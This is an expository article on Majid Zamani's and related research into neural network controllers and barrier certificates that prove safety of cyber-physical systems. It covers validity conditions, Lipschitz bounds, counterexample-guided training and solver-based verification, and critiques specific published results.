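# Majid Zamani on neural network controllers and neural barrier certificates

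## What has to be proved about a neural network controller

Majid Zamani is a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he leads the Hybrid Control Systems Lab. He describes his field on his own page as the verification and control of cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars, drones and power networks in which software steers physical parts. In much of his work, he looks for mathematical proofs that such a machine will never reach a dangerous state.

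In some of this work, neural networks provide both the controller and the proof that it is safe. A controller is a rule that picks the next command, such as a steering angle, based on the machine's current state. A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. The states in which the machine may start get low numbers, the dangerous states get high ones, and the machine's motion can never take it from low to high. Finding such a function proves, without simulation, that the machine cannot reach a dangerous state. A certificate paired with a controller that makes it valid is called a control barrier certificate.

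The central paper here is *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems* (2023), by Mahathi Anand of LMU Munich and Zamani. They want a proof because training alone does not guarantee that a neural certificate is correct, so such a certificate "cannot be applied to safety-critical systems without further verification".

Zamani has explained the motive at more length in remarks specifically about driving software. In CU Boulder's *New CS faculty Zamani wants to make self-driving cars safer* (2019), he called the design of the core controllers "ad-hoc and error prone" and complained that industry relied on field testing alone. He also conceded that a proved design may still not be fully correct on a real road, since the proof holds only under its modelling assumptions. His argument against testing in CU Boulder's *Toward safer self-driving cars* was that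 even if engineers have solved 98 percent of the problem, the other 2 percent is enormous against the millions of miles that people drive each day.

*Is the World Ready for Self-Driving Cars?*, an article in the CU Boulder alumni magazine *Coloradan*, presents Zamani as an advocate of models built from physical laws. Yet his 2022 grant from the US National Science Foundation was for work that does without a model. Companies, he said in CU Boulder's *Zamani CAREER award to bridge the gap between industry and academia*, have the car or its simulator but not "the precise mathematical model for it". Both positions share a requirement he stated in the alumni magazine, that anyone who derives a model from data must be able to quantify its error. The 2023 paper takes the approach without a model.

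### The system and the three conditions

Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the system has a state x(t), a list of n numbers such as positions and speeds, and receives a control input u(t), a list of m numbers. The next state is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

The transition map f takes any state in the state set X and any input in the input set U to the next state in X. A controller is a function g from X to U that sets the input to u(t) = g(x(t)). The system then runs by itself as x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(x(t))), which engineers call the closed loop.

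The designer then marks out two parts of X: the initial states X₀, where the system may start, and the unsafe states Xᵤ. The closed loop is safe if no sequence of states that begins in X₀ ever enters Xᵤ, however long the system runs. Safety covers only what the designer has put into Xᵤ. The CU Boulder article on the grant gives the example of a car that is required only to avoid crashing, which might regularly break the speed limit unless someone adds the limit to the requirements.

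Anand and Zamani also assume that the formula for f is unknown, but that one can query a black box, such as a simulator, for the next state given any chosen state and input. The task is to find a safe controller g from finitely many such queries. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, keep this set-up and add a variant in which u is a disturbance that nobody chooses, so safety has to hold for every possible sequence of inputs.

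Anand and Zamani call a function B from X to the real numbers a control barrier certificate if some controller g makes three conditions true:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x,
- B(f(x, g(x))) ≤ B(x) for every state x in X.

These conditions imply safety. If the system starts in X₀, the condition on initial states gives B(x(0)) ≤ 0. By the no-increase condition, B(x(t+1)) ≤ B(x(t)) at every step, so B(x(t)) ≤ B(x(0)) ≤ 0 at every time t. Since B is positive at every unsafe state, x(t) is never unsafe. The proof doesn't require knowing where the system actually goes, so checking a single step from each state is enough to cover an infinite future.

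It matters that the no-increase condition covers the whole state set. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the method for safety in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). They worked in continuous time, and their main theorem required only that B not be increasing at the states where B(x) = 0. That is slightly too weak. If x moves to the right at constant speed 1 and B(x) = x³, the rate of change of B at x = 0 is zero, so the condition holds, but B still goes from negative to positive. A strict inequality fixes this, and Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues use one in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026). In discrete time, even a strict inequality at the zero level is not enough, because the system can jump over that level without landing on it.

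In principle, every safe system has a certificate. Let B(x) be 1 if the closed loop started at x ever enters Xᵤ, and 0 if it never does. For a safe system, this B meets all three conditions. Alavi and colleagues state the same equivalence for a somewhat looser definition, in which B may rise as long as it stays below a fixed level. But writing this B down requires already knowing which starting states lead to Xᵤ, and it jumps from 0 to 1, which a polynomial or a continuous network cannot do. The difficulty is finding a certificate in a form that a computer can handle, and a failed search does not show that the system is unsafe.

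### An example by hand

One example is a system with one state variable x on the interval [−2, 2], transition map f(x, u) = x + u and controller g(x) = −0.1x. The closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), or f(x) = 0.9x for short. The initial states are those with |x| ≤ 0.5, the unsafe states are those with |x| > 1.5, and the candidate barrier certificate is B(x) = x² − 1.

On the initial states x² is at most 0.25, so B(x) ≤ −0.75. On the unsafe states x² is more than 2.25, so B(x) > 1.25. For the step from one state to the next,

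B(0.9x) − B(x) = 0.81x² − x² = −0.19x² ≤ 0.

All three conditions hold, so the system is safe for all time. For example, the first three states starting from x = 0.5 are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, and the corresponding values of B are −0.75, −0.7975 and −0.836.

At x = 0 the system stays where it is, so B keeps its value and the no-increase condition holds as an equality, with no margin. The same is true for any choice of B at any state that the closed loop maps to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map of a closed, bounded box into itself has at least one such state. A proof method that needs the no-increase condition to hold with a margin at every state will therefore fail at such states.

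### From polynomials to neural networks

The calculation above worked because −0.19x² is clearly never positive. For a larger system, one has to find B and then prove that an inequality holds at infinitely many states. Prajna and Jadbabaie remarked that the second task is hard in general, even when B is known. They therefore assumed that the system's equations, the descriptions of the sets and B itself are all polynomials. One then fixes a degree for B and has a computer choose its coefficients so that each expression that must not be negative is a sum of squares of polynomials, which cannot be negative anywhere. In the example, B(x) − B(0.9x) = 0.19x² is the square of √0.19·x, so it is not negative for any x in the interval. Finding such decompositions is a convex optimisation problem, for which good algorithms exist.

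The method requires choosing the certificate's degree in advance, and there may be no certificate of that degree. The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 1,001 coefficients in 10 variables and about 4.6 million in 100. In their survey of the field, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) add that the problem stops being convex when one looks for the controller at the same time, because the unknown coefficients of B and those of g then multiply one another. The method also needs a formula for f, since one has to write out B(x) − B(f(x, g(x))) before splitting it into squares.

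A neural network removes the need to guess a form for B, because large enough networks can approximate any continuous function. Dawson and colleagues point out that polynomials of high enough degree can do the same. But as the number of variables grows, networks need far fewer parameters than polynomials. With 100 variables and 64 units in the first layer, for example, that layer has 6,400 weights.

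Training does not need the equations either. One samples many states at random and measures how much B violates each condition at each state, counting zero where the condition holds. The training error is the average of these violations, and the usual algorithms adjust the network's weights to reduce it. Evaluating the no-increase condition at a sampled state requires only the next state, which a simulator can provide. If g is also a network, minimizing the same error trains both together.

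### Between the samples

Even if training ends with an error of exactly zero, the conditions are known to hold only at the sampled states. In the example, with B(x) = x² − 1 as before, the training error is zero for samples spaced 0.1 apart from −2 to 2. A second system could have the same transition map except between 0.3 and 0.4, where the map climbs steeply to 1.8 at x = 0.35 and comes down again. The training error would still be zero, because each sampled state has the same next state in both systems. But the second system takes the initial state 0.35 to the unsafe state 1.8 in a single step.

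More samples do not settle the question, because the spike can be arbitrarily thin. A limit on how steep f can be rules it out. If f changes by at most one unit for each unit of change in x, and f(0.3) = 0.27, then f(0.35) can be at most 0.32. Such a limit is called a Lipschitz constant, and finitely many samples alone cannot establish it. For an unknown system, it has to be assumed or derived from other knowledge of the machine.

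Knowing f exactly would remove only part of the problem, because the value of the network B can also change between the samples. It might fall below zero on a small part of the unsafe set that no sample happened to hit. Kranzlmüller and colleagues, who do assume known equations, say that ordinary training errors cannot guarantee safety because they are computed at only finitely many points. Dawson and colleagues call a zero error "statistical evidence of validity", which is fair if the samples are random and numerous. Such evidence is useful to an engineer, but it does not meet Zamani's standard, because a random sample tends to miss a failure confined to a small set of rare states, and a car that drives for long enough will reach one of them.

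The conditions can be proved during training or after it. If the proof is built into training, a run that ends successfully has established the conditions at every state. Anand and Zamani do this with an inequality they call the validity condition, which uses Lipschitz constants to extend the conditions from the samples to the states around them. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do it by computing the training error over whole regions of states instead of single points. The alternative is to train on samples in the ordinary way and then check the finished network, typically with a solver that looks for a state where a condition fails. Any state it finds goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats. Anand and Zamani object that checking afterwards takes a lot of computation and that most such methods need the equations of the system, which the companies in Zamani's account of industry do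 not have.

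## Training a certificate and a controller that need no later check

A certificate that meets the barrier conditions at every sample may still fail at the states in between. Anand and Zamani rule this out by training the networks to meet the conditions with a margin at every sample. They also limit how steep the networks can be, so that the margin covers any change between a sample and the states around it.

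### The validity condition

The method first covers the state set X with small boxes and uses their centres x₁, …, x_N as samples. Let ε̂ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest sample. For equal square boxes, ε̂ is half a box's diagonal. The initial states X₀ and the unsafe states Xᵤ get separate covers, so every initial state is within ε̂ of an initial sample and every unsafe state is within ε̂ of an unsafe sample. For each sample, the simulator computes the next state under the controller.

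The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) contrasts such grids with random sampling, which leaves some probability that the conditions fail somewhere. A grid combined with Lipschitz constants can give a guarantee without probabilities. This requires starting the system in every box, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a real machine.

At the samples, the networks have to satisfy the three conditions with an extra number η:

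- B(xᵢ) ≤ η for every initial sample,
- B(xᵢ) ≥ δ − η for every unsafe sample, where δ is a small positive number,
- B(f(xᵢ, g(xᵢ))) − B(xᵢ) ≤ η for every sample.

If η is negative, the conditions hold at the samples with a margin of |η|. The next step is to find how much that margin can shrink within a distance ε̂ of a sample.

Let L_b and L_g be Lipschitz constants of the certificate B and the controller g. For the transition map f, let L_x limit how much the next state changes per unit change of the state, and L_u how much it changes per unit change of the input. If x moves by a distance d, the input g(x) changes by at most L_g·d, and the next state by at most K·d, where K = L_x + L_g·L_u. So B at the next state changes by at most L_b·K·d, while B(x) itself changes by at most L_b·d. The left-hand side of the no-increase condition therefore has the Lipschitz constant

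L_max = L_b(L_x + L_g·L_u + 1) = L_b(K + 1),

which is also large enough for the other two conditions. The validity condition is

L_max·ε̂ + η ≤ 0.

Anand and Zamani state without proof that this inequality extends the three conditions to all states, but the argument is short. For any initial state x and an initial sample xᵢ within ε̂ of it, B(x) ≤ B(xᵢ) + L_b·ε̂ ≤ η + L_max·ε̂ ≤ 0. For any unsafe state x and an unsafe sample xᵢ within ε̂ of it, B(x) ≥ B(xᵢ) − L_b·ε̂ ≥ δ − η − L_max·ε̂ ≥ δ > 0. For any state x in X, the change in B over one step is at most η at the nearest sample. The change at x is at most L_max·ε̂ larger, so it is at most zero. In *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025) write out the same argument for a different property, that trajectories under similar inputs draw together.

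### Keeping the networks from becoming steep

The constants L_x and L_u are properties of the system, but the designer chooses L_b and L_g before training. Both networks use ReLU layers, in which each unit outputs max(0, s) for a weighted sum s of its inputs. The certificate network outputs a single unclipped number. The controller's output is clipped to a box inside the input set U, so it cannot command more than the motor can deliver.

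A matrix inequality enforces the limit on each network. For a certificate with one hidden layer, B(x) = W₁·ReLU(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, the matrix is, with semicolons between its rows,

M = [ L_b²·I, −W₀ᵀΛ, 0 ; −ΛW₀, 2Λ, −W₁ᵀ ; 0, −W₁, 1 ].

Here I is the identity matrix, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. If vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, then L_b is a valid Lipschitz constant for B. To see why, take two states that differ by d, and let z be the resulting difference in the output of the hidden layer. The slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so each entry of z lies between 0 and the matching entry of W₀d. This means that zᵀΛ(W₀d − z) ≥ 0. Setting v = (d, z, W₁z) gives

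vᵀMv = L_b²‖d‖² − 2zᵀΛ(W₀d − z) − (W₁z)² ≥ 0,

and so (W₁z)² ≤ L_b²‖d‖². Since W₁z is exactly the change in B, the certificate changes by at most L_b per unit of distance. Deeper networks have a larger matrix with the same pattern.

### The loss and the stopping rule

The training loss has three parts. The first sums the networks' violations of the three conditions with η over all samples. The second is max(0, L_max·ε̂ + η), the violation of the validity condition. Training adjusts η together with the weights, and without this term it could satisfy the sample conditions just by raising η. The third is −log det M for each network, multiplied by a positive coefficient. This term grows without limit as M approaches the point where the matrix inequality fails, which keeps the weights within the permitted set. Training has to start with weights in that set, which sufficiently small initial weights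 ensure.

Training stops successfully when the violations are exactly zero and the log-determinant part is not positive. Anand and Zamani conclude that the system is then safe under the trained controller. The rule has a small weakness, because a matrix with two negative eigenvalues can also have a positive determinant, and an optimiser that moves in finite steps can land on such a matrix. The weights may also shift between batches of samples. A prudent final check is to freeze the weights, recompute the violations at all samples and compute the eigenvalues of M, which takes one more pass over the data and no solver.

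Training with a black box also requires querying the simulator again whenever the controller changes, because the next states change too. To adjust the controller's weights, the optimiser also needs the derivative of the next state with respect to the input. A simulator that returns only states does not provide this derivative, but one can approximate it by querying a slightly different input. An inaccurate derivative can slow training but cannot invalidate the proof, which depends only on the final networks.

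If training does not converge, the system may be either safe or unsafe. The grid may be too coarse, the networks too small or the initial weights unsuitable. The only option is to change these and train again.

### The inverted pendulum

Anand and Zamani test the method on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The state consists of the angle x₁ from the vertical and the angular velocity x₂, and the input u is a torque between −10 and 10. With a time step of 0.01 seconds and a mass and length of 1, the next state is

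(x₁ + 0.01x₂, x₂ + 0.01(9.8 sin x₁ + u)).

Both variables range from −π/4 to π/4. The pendulum starts with both within π/15 of zero (12 degrees for the angle), and a state is unsafe if either is more than π/6 from zero (30 degrees). The method treats these equations as unknown, apart from the constants L_x = 1.1 and L_u = 0.01.

The certificate has one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and the controller has one of 5. With L_b = 2, L_g = 22 and ε̂ = 0.00016, training ended at η = −0.0007637. Successful runs averaged about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, plus 7 seconds to generate the data.

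The paper gives L_max as 4.2, but its own formula gives 2(1.1 + 22·0.01 + 1) = 4.64. The printed value is what one gets by leaving out the controller's term L_g·L_u. The slip does no harm here, because the validity condition holds with either value:

4.2·0.00016 − 0.0007637 = −0.0000917,

4.64·0.00016 − 0.0007637 = −0.0000213.

The paper does not give the number of samples, but a square grid would need about 48 million, which is a lot for a system with two state variables. If half the diagonal of each box is 0.00016, its side is about 0.000226. The state set is π/2 wide, so it takes about 6,940 boxes in each direction. Alavi and colleagues, who use the method as a baseline, cite dense sampling as one reason such methods scale poorly.

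The grid has to be this fine because the pendulum moves so little in one time step. B can fall by at most L_b times the distance that the system moves, and it has to fall by at least L_b(K + 1)·ε̂ at every sample, so ε̂ can be at most the length of the shortest step divided by K + 1. Multiplying B by a constant doesn't change this limit, because it scales the margin and L_b by the same factor.

### Where the Lipschitz constants come from

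The proof holds only if L_x and L_u are true upper bounds. For the pendulum they are, since the equations give an L_x of about 1.06 and an L_u of exactly 0.01. But this check uses the equations that the method is supposed to do without. The reported networks also meet the validity condition only narrowly, and would fail it if L_x were 1.2 instead of 1.1.

For systems whose constants are not available, Anand and Zamani suggest estimating them from data with a reverse Weibull distribution. Their method measures the slope of f between many pairs of points, keeps the largest slope from each batch, and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. That upper end is the estimate. The measured slopes alone give only a lower bound on the true constant. The estimate goes beyond them only by relying on a statistical assumption, and a thin spike that no pair of points touches would not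 affect it.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also assumes a known Lipschitz constant, and defends this as reasonable because many methods can estimate one from data. Being able to estimate the constant makes such approaches usable, but the guarantee is no longer deterministic if it relies on an estimate. Deriving the constant from partial knowledge of the machine is safer. For the pendulum, L_u is the time step divided by the product of the mass and the squared length, so lower limits on the mass and length give an upper bound on L_u.

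### The gap around an equilibrium

As the example f(x) = 0.9x showed, B cannot decrease at an equilibrium, a state x* that the closed loop maps to itself. Anand and Zamani note that training may therefore never converge when the data contain an equilibrium. To avoid this, they remove a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the training data, "without any loss of generality".

They describe this as a problem in some cases, but on a complete grid it always arises. At the sample nearest to the state in X where B is lowest, B is at most L_b·ε̂ above its minimum. The margin requires B to fall there by at least L_max·ε̂, which is more than L_b·ε̂. The next state would then be in X with a value of B below the minimum, which is impossible. The pendulum can leave X from a corner, but the same argument works for the states with B ≤ 0, from which a single step is too short to leave X. So the pendulum's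 training data must have had a hole too, and the paper does not give its size.

The hole cannot have been tiny. B can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the system has to move by at least 0.0007637/2 ≈ 0.00038 in one step from every remaining sample. Where the motor's torque exactly cancels gravity, only the angle changes, by 0.01 times the angular velocity. Samples there must therefore have been removed if their angular velocity was below about 0.038, which is more than 150 boxes from zero.

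Once these samples are removed, the states in the hole no longer have a sample within ε̂, so the proof does not cover how B behaves there. The system could enter the hole with B ≤ 0 and leave it with B > 0. B would not rise again outside the hole, but the system could still reach an unsafe state where B has a smaller positive value.

One extra inequality repairs the proof. Let the hole lie inside a ball of radius r around x*, large enough to contain the whole boxes whose centres one has removed. For any state x in this ball, the next state is at most K·r away from x*, because the closed loop maps x* to itself and has the Lipschitz constant K. Therefore

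B(f(x, g(x))) ≤ B(x*) + L_b·K·r,

and the right-hand side is at most zero if

B(x*) ≤ −L_b(L_x + L_g·L_u)·r.

The next state then has B ≤ 0 if the current state is inside the ball, and B does not increase if the current state is outside it. A state with B ≤ 0 therefore always leads to another state with B ≤ 0, so a system that starts in X₀ never reaches an unsafe state. B may now rise inside the ball, which breaks the no-increase condition as Anand and Zamani state it. But safety requires only the weaker condition that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B ≤ 0 at the next state. *Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2024) uses this weaker condition to define barrier certificates.

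For the pendulum K is 1.32, so a hole of radius 0.05 requires B(x*) ≤ −0.132. If the equilibrium is the upright position, the nearest unsafe states are about 0.52 away, and a certificate with slope at most 2 could go as low as about −1.05 at the equilibrium. The requirement is therefore easy to add to the loss, and for a trained network, evaluating B at x* is enough to check it. If the equilibrium is not known exactly, one can query the next state from the centre of any ball that contains the hole and require B at that next state to be at most −L_b·K·r.

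*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) applies the same idea to the whole region where B ≤ 0. The further B is below zero, the more it can safely rise, so the samples can be further apart. The grid is therefore finest near the boundary B = 0 and gets coarser towards the interior.

### Noise and properties beyond safety

Taheri adapts the method to unknown systems with random noise in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a poster from a project that Zamani co-supervised. The certificate B is never negative, is at most γ on the initial states and at least λ on the unsafe ones, and does not rise on average. It therefore reaches λ with probability at most γ/λ, so the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − γ/λ. Since the average over the noise is unknown, Taheri replaces it with the mean of repeated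 simulations plus an allowance for error, and uses a condition of the same form, Lε + η ≤ 0, to cover the states between samples. For a noisy pendulum with γ = 1 and λ = 25, Taheri reports a safety probability of at least 0.96, with a confidence of 99.76 percent. The printed settings cannot all be right, because the error allowance of 2 would require B to fall by more than 2 on average, but B lies between 0 and 1 on the initial states. Taheri and Zamani (2025) also treat systems with noise in *Neural Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Control Systems*.

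Other work extends the approach to properties beyond avoiding unsafe states, such as visiting some region only finitely often. Murali and colleagues introduced closure certificates for this purpose. These are functions T of two states that are non-negative whenever the system can get from the first state to the second. Nadali, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Closure Certificates*, train T as a neural network on a grid and prove a validity condition of the same kind. One of their tests is a pendulum whose neural controller they trained with the 2023 method. They estimate the Lipschitz constant after training, so the doubts about estimated constants apply here as well. The conditions also involve up to three states at once, which makes training slow, and an oscillator with a single state variable took 5 hours. The equilibrium problem also recurs. Apart from some bookkeeping for the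 property, training requires T(x, y) to exceed T(f(x), y) by a margin at every sampled x, which is impossible at an equilibrium because the two are equal. The printed conditions make no exception for such states, so it is unclear how the pendulum could have met them.

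## Checking a trained certificate with a solver

Training B on far fewer samples, with no limit on its steepness, avoids the fine grid that the validity condition requires. A solver then has to search the whole state set for a state where a condition fails.

### Searching for a violation

The search uses the negation of the three barrier conditions. B fails if some state x in X satisfies

(x ∈ X₀ and B(x) > 0) or (x ∈ Xᵤ and B(x) ≤ 0) or B(f(x, g(x))) > B(x).

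An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver either finds values that make a formula true or shows that there are none. Here, the formula is true for any state in X that violates the certificate's conditions. If there are no such states, the conditions hold at every state in X, whether or not training sampled it, and the system is safe. If the solver finds one, that counterexample is added to the training data.

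For the system f(x) = 0.9x with B(x) = x² − 1, the solver searches for an x with |x| ≤ 0.5 and x² > 1, or |x| > 1.5 and x² ≤ 1, or −0.19x² > 0. No such x exists. With B(x) = x² − 0.2, the solver could return x = 0.5, an initial state where B is 0.05.

Z3, a widely used solver, is exact both when it reports a counterexample and when it reports that none exists, but it cannot handle sines, exponentials and other non-polynomial terms. The solver dReal handles them up to a small tolerance δ. It splits X into boxes, computes bounds on each expression over a box, and discards the box if the bounds rule out a violation. The bounds always contain the true values, so if dReal discards every box, no counterexample exists. If a very small box remains, dReal returns it. This shows only that the formula has a solution once each inequality is loosened by δ, so the state may only come close to violating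 a condition. A false counterexample wastes some time but does not make the proof unsound, because it is only added to the training samples.

At an equilibrium, though, the solver can keep returning false counterexamples. In the example, loosening −0.19x² > 0 by δ gives −0.19x² > −δ, which is true at x = 0. More training cannot help, since no certificate has a margin there. One solution is to check only the weaker condition that also repairs Anand and Zamani's proof, by searching for a state with B(x) ≤ 0 whose next state has B > 0.

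### The counterexample loop

Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) describe an early version of the loop for neural barrier certificates in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*. They start from 500 or 1,000 random states and alternate between training and checking until the solver finds no counterexample, a procedure generally called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Because a single state adds little training data, they scatter random points around each counterexample and move them in the direction that increases the violation.

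None of the eight test systems needed more than eight rounds. One of them, an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, has three state variables and took 500 samples, one round, 20 seconds of training and 0.01 seconds of checking. An earlier method, which trained on a uniform grid and checked only at the end, used about 2.1 million samples and 3,165 seconds of training on the same problem. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because retraining can repair one place and break another.

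Peruffo and colleagues work in continuous time, and their formula describes states where B(x) = 0 and B is increasing. This negates the non-strict condition, which is slightly too weak, as the example B(x) = x³ showed. The formula should therefore also include states where B(x) = 0 and the rate of change of B is exactly zero.

### When the controller is also a network

*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) trains a controller network and a certificate network together, as Anand and Zamani later did. After training, the weights are fixed, so each network is an explicit formula in x. The formula given to the solver includes both, with g(x) substituted into f.

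This makes the check harder. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and the solver may have to consider both cases. For Anand and Zamani's pendulum, the no-increase condition contains the controller's 5 hidden units once and the certificate's 20 twice, at x and at the next state. That makes 45 units and up to 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) on/off combinations. Most of them never occur in the two-dimensional state set, but the solver still has to rule them out.

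If the check fails, Zhao and colleagues increase the margins required by the training loss at the samples and train further, without feeding counterexamples back into training. For a car that has to follow a straight line, the networks trained without margins failed the check, but training with a margin of 0.01 on the rate of change of B was enough to pass.

### Certificates that look several steps ahead

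The loop has a better chance of success if more functions count as certificates. Anand, Murali, Trivedi and Zamani introduced a weaker set of conditions in 2021. Write f(x) for the next state of the closed loop and fᵏ(x) for the state k steps after x. A function B is a k-inductive barrier certificate if, for some whole number k ≥ 1 and some ε ≥ 0,

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x,
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state x,
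- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) + ε for every state x in X,
- B(fᵏ(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state x in X.

B may now rise by up to ε in one step, but after k steps it must be at or below its starting value. For k = 1, these are the ordinary conditions.

The system still never reaches an unsafe state, because B never exceeds (k − 1)ε. At an initial state, B ≤ 0. Over the next k − 1 steps B rises by at most ε each time, so it stays at or below (k − 1)ε. After step k it is at most zero again, and the same argument applies from there.

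An example is the system that takes (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0.4x₁), with |x₁| ≤ 2 and |x₂| ≤ 1. The initial states are those within distance 1 of the origin, the unsafe states are those more than 2 away, and B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. From the state (0, 1) the system goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.8), so B goes from 0 to 3 to −0.36. Because B rises on the first step, it is not an ordinary certificate. But one step never raises B by more than 3, two steps multiply both variables by 0.8 and so never raise B, and B is above 3 on the unsafe states. B is therefore a k-inductive certificate with k = 2 and ε = 3. The system also has an ordinary certificate, x₁²/4 + x₂² − 1, but looking two steps ahead makes it possible to use B, the more obvious function.

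### A system reconstructed from seven states

In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine this definition with the counterexample loop. They require the one-step condition only where B ≤ (k − 1)ε and the k-step condition only where B ≤ 0, which is enough for the safety argument. They start with a closed-loop system and do not train a controller.

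A solver needs a formula for f, which they obtain from data. They assume that each variable of the next state is a weighted sum of terms from a known list, with unknown weights. Each observed step gives one linear equation for the weights of each variable. With N terms, N steps are enough to determine all the weights if the vectors of term values at those steps are linearly independent.

Their main example has two state variables, both between −2 and 2, and the next state is

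(x₁ + 0.1(x₂ + e^(−x₁) + sin² x₁), x₂ + 0.1(x₁ − sin² x₁ + cos² x₁)).

The system starts with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −2 and −1. The unsafe states are those with x₁ between −0.5 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1.8. The list has six terms: x₁, x₂, e^(−x₁), e^(−x₂), sin² x₁ and cos² x₁. Of these, e^(−x₂) does not occur in the true system and gets a weight of zero. One trajectory of length 7 is enough because it contains six steps, as many as there are terms.

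The certificate network has four hidden neurons, two that compute sines and two that compute cosines, and the settings are k = 2 and ε = 0.1. Wooding and colleagues first trained the network on 1,000 states. dReal found a counterexample to the resulting candidate, which was above zero on some initial states and below 0.1 in a corner of the unsafe set. They added 20 points within 0.1 of the counterexample and trained the network again. dReal found no counterexample to the second candidate, which proves that it is a valid certificate for the reconstructed system.

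The same function fails the ordinary one-step conditions, with a counterexample near (0.639, −2). This counterexample does not prove Wooding and colleagues' conclusion that only the k-inductive conditions could have given a valid certificate. With their printed coefficients, B rises there from −0.2014 to −0.1980, which is still well below zero, so the function might still pass the weaker one-step condition that B ≤ 0 now implies B ≤ 0 at the next step. One step later B is −0.1965, so the printed function narrowly fails the two-step condition too. Rounding the coefficients to two decimals can explain this failure, and dReal's proof applies to the unrounded network.

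The definition also assumes that the system never leaves X, but this system does. From the initial state (1.5, −1), x₁ passes 2 after 11 steps. The proof therefore holds only until the system leaves X.

The method can work from so little data only if the data are free of noise and the list contains every term of the true dynamics. In the seven observed states, x₁ stays between about 0.47 and 0.56. Over this range the terms are almost linearly dependent, so a tiny measurement error can change the weights a lot, and the solver then proves safety for the wrong system. Wooding and colleagues suggest that existing work on noisy data could extend the method. A missing term is also hard to notice, because six weights can fit six steps exactly even when the list is wrong. A simple test would be to observe a few more steps and compare them with the formula.

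### Objections to checking afterwards

Reported solver times support Anand and Zamani's objection to the amount of computation needed to check a certificate after training. For a family of linear systems, Peruffo and colleagues' check took 0.17 seconds with four variables, 1.3 seconds with six and 75 seconds with eight, although the certificate had only two hidden neurons. Larger networks take longer to check. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, call the check the main computational bottleneck. dReal took 635 seconds for one of their certificates with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and did not finish in time for another of the same size.

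A failed check is still useful because the counterexample shows where the certificate is wrong, which a failed training run with the validity condition does not. The loop also needs far fewer samples. Peruffo and colleagues started with 500 to 1,000, while the 2023 pendulum example used about 48 million, although the comparison is rough because the systems differ.

Wooding and colleagues only partly answer the other objection, that most such checks require the equations. They replace the equations with a list of terms, while Anand and Zamani use Lipschitz constants. Finitely many observations cannot confirm either assumption. The list is the stronger one, since it fixes f everywhere once the weights are known. It suits a machine when engineers understand its physics but have not measured its masses and friction. A Lipschitz constant is easier to defend for a simulator whose contents are unknown.

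### Faster checks and partial ones

Several recent methods make the check faster, mostly for continuous-time systems with known equations. Vertovec and colleagues use bound propagation. On a small region of states, their method encloses each activation function between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the layers, which gives linear bounds on B and its slope. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the conditions hold, it splits the region and tries again. The certificate that took dReal 635 seconds took 1.66 seconds this way, and a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds. The hardest case took 36 minutes and required about 3 million regions.

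Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, use the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the state space. Their method finds one piece that contains states with B = 0 and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has found all such pieces. B has a constant slope on each piece, and the method checks there that the system never crosses from the safe side to the other. This condition is exact, so a violation refutes the certificate. The method decided all 24 test cases and refuted seven of them. It took between 4 seconds, for a system with two variables, and almost nine hours, for one with six variables and a network of only 24 hidden neurons.

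Kranzlmüller and colleagues avoid a separate check by computing the training error over whole regions. Their method, set-based training, succeeded on all 13 test systems from each of ten random starts. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 seconds on average, compared with 47.7 seconds for Fossil, a tool that runs the counterexample loop. Fossil succeeded in 80 percent of its runs on that system. But on a system with an exponential term, Fossil took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

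If no method can prove the certificate on the whole state set, a monitor can still check it while the machine is running. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe a monitor that reads the state at regular intervals, computes a region containing every state the system could reach soon, and checks the certificate there. If each check finishes before the next reading, the monitor gives a warning early enough for a backup controller to act, for example by stopping a vehicle.

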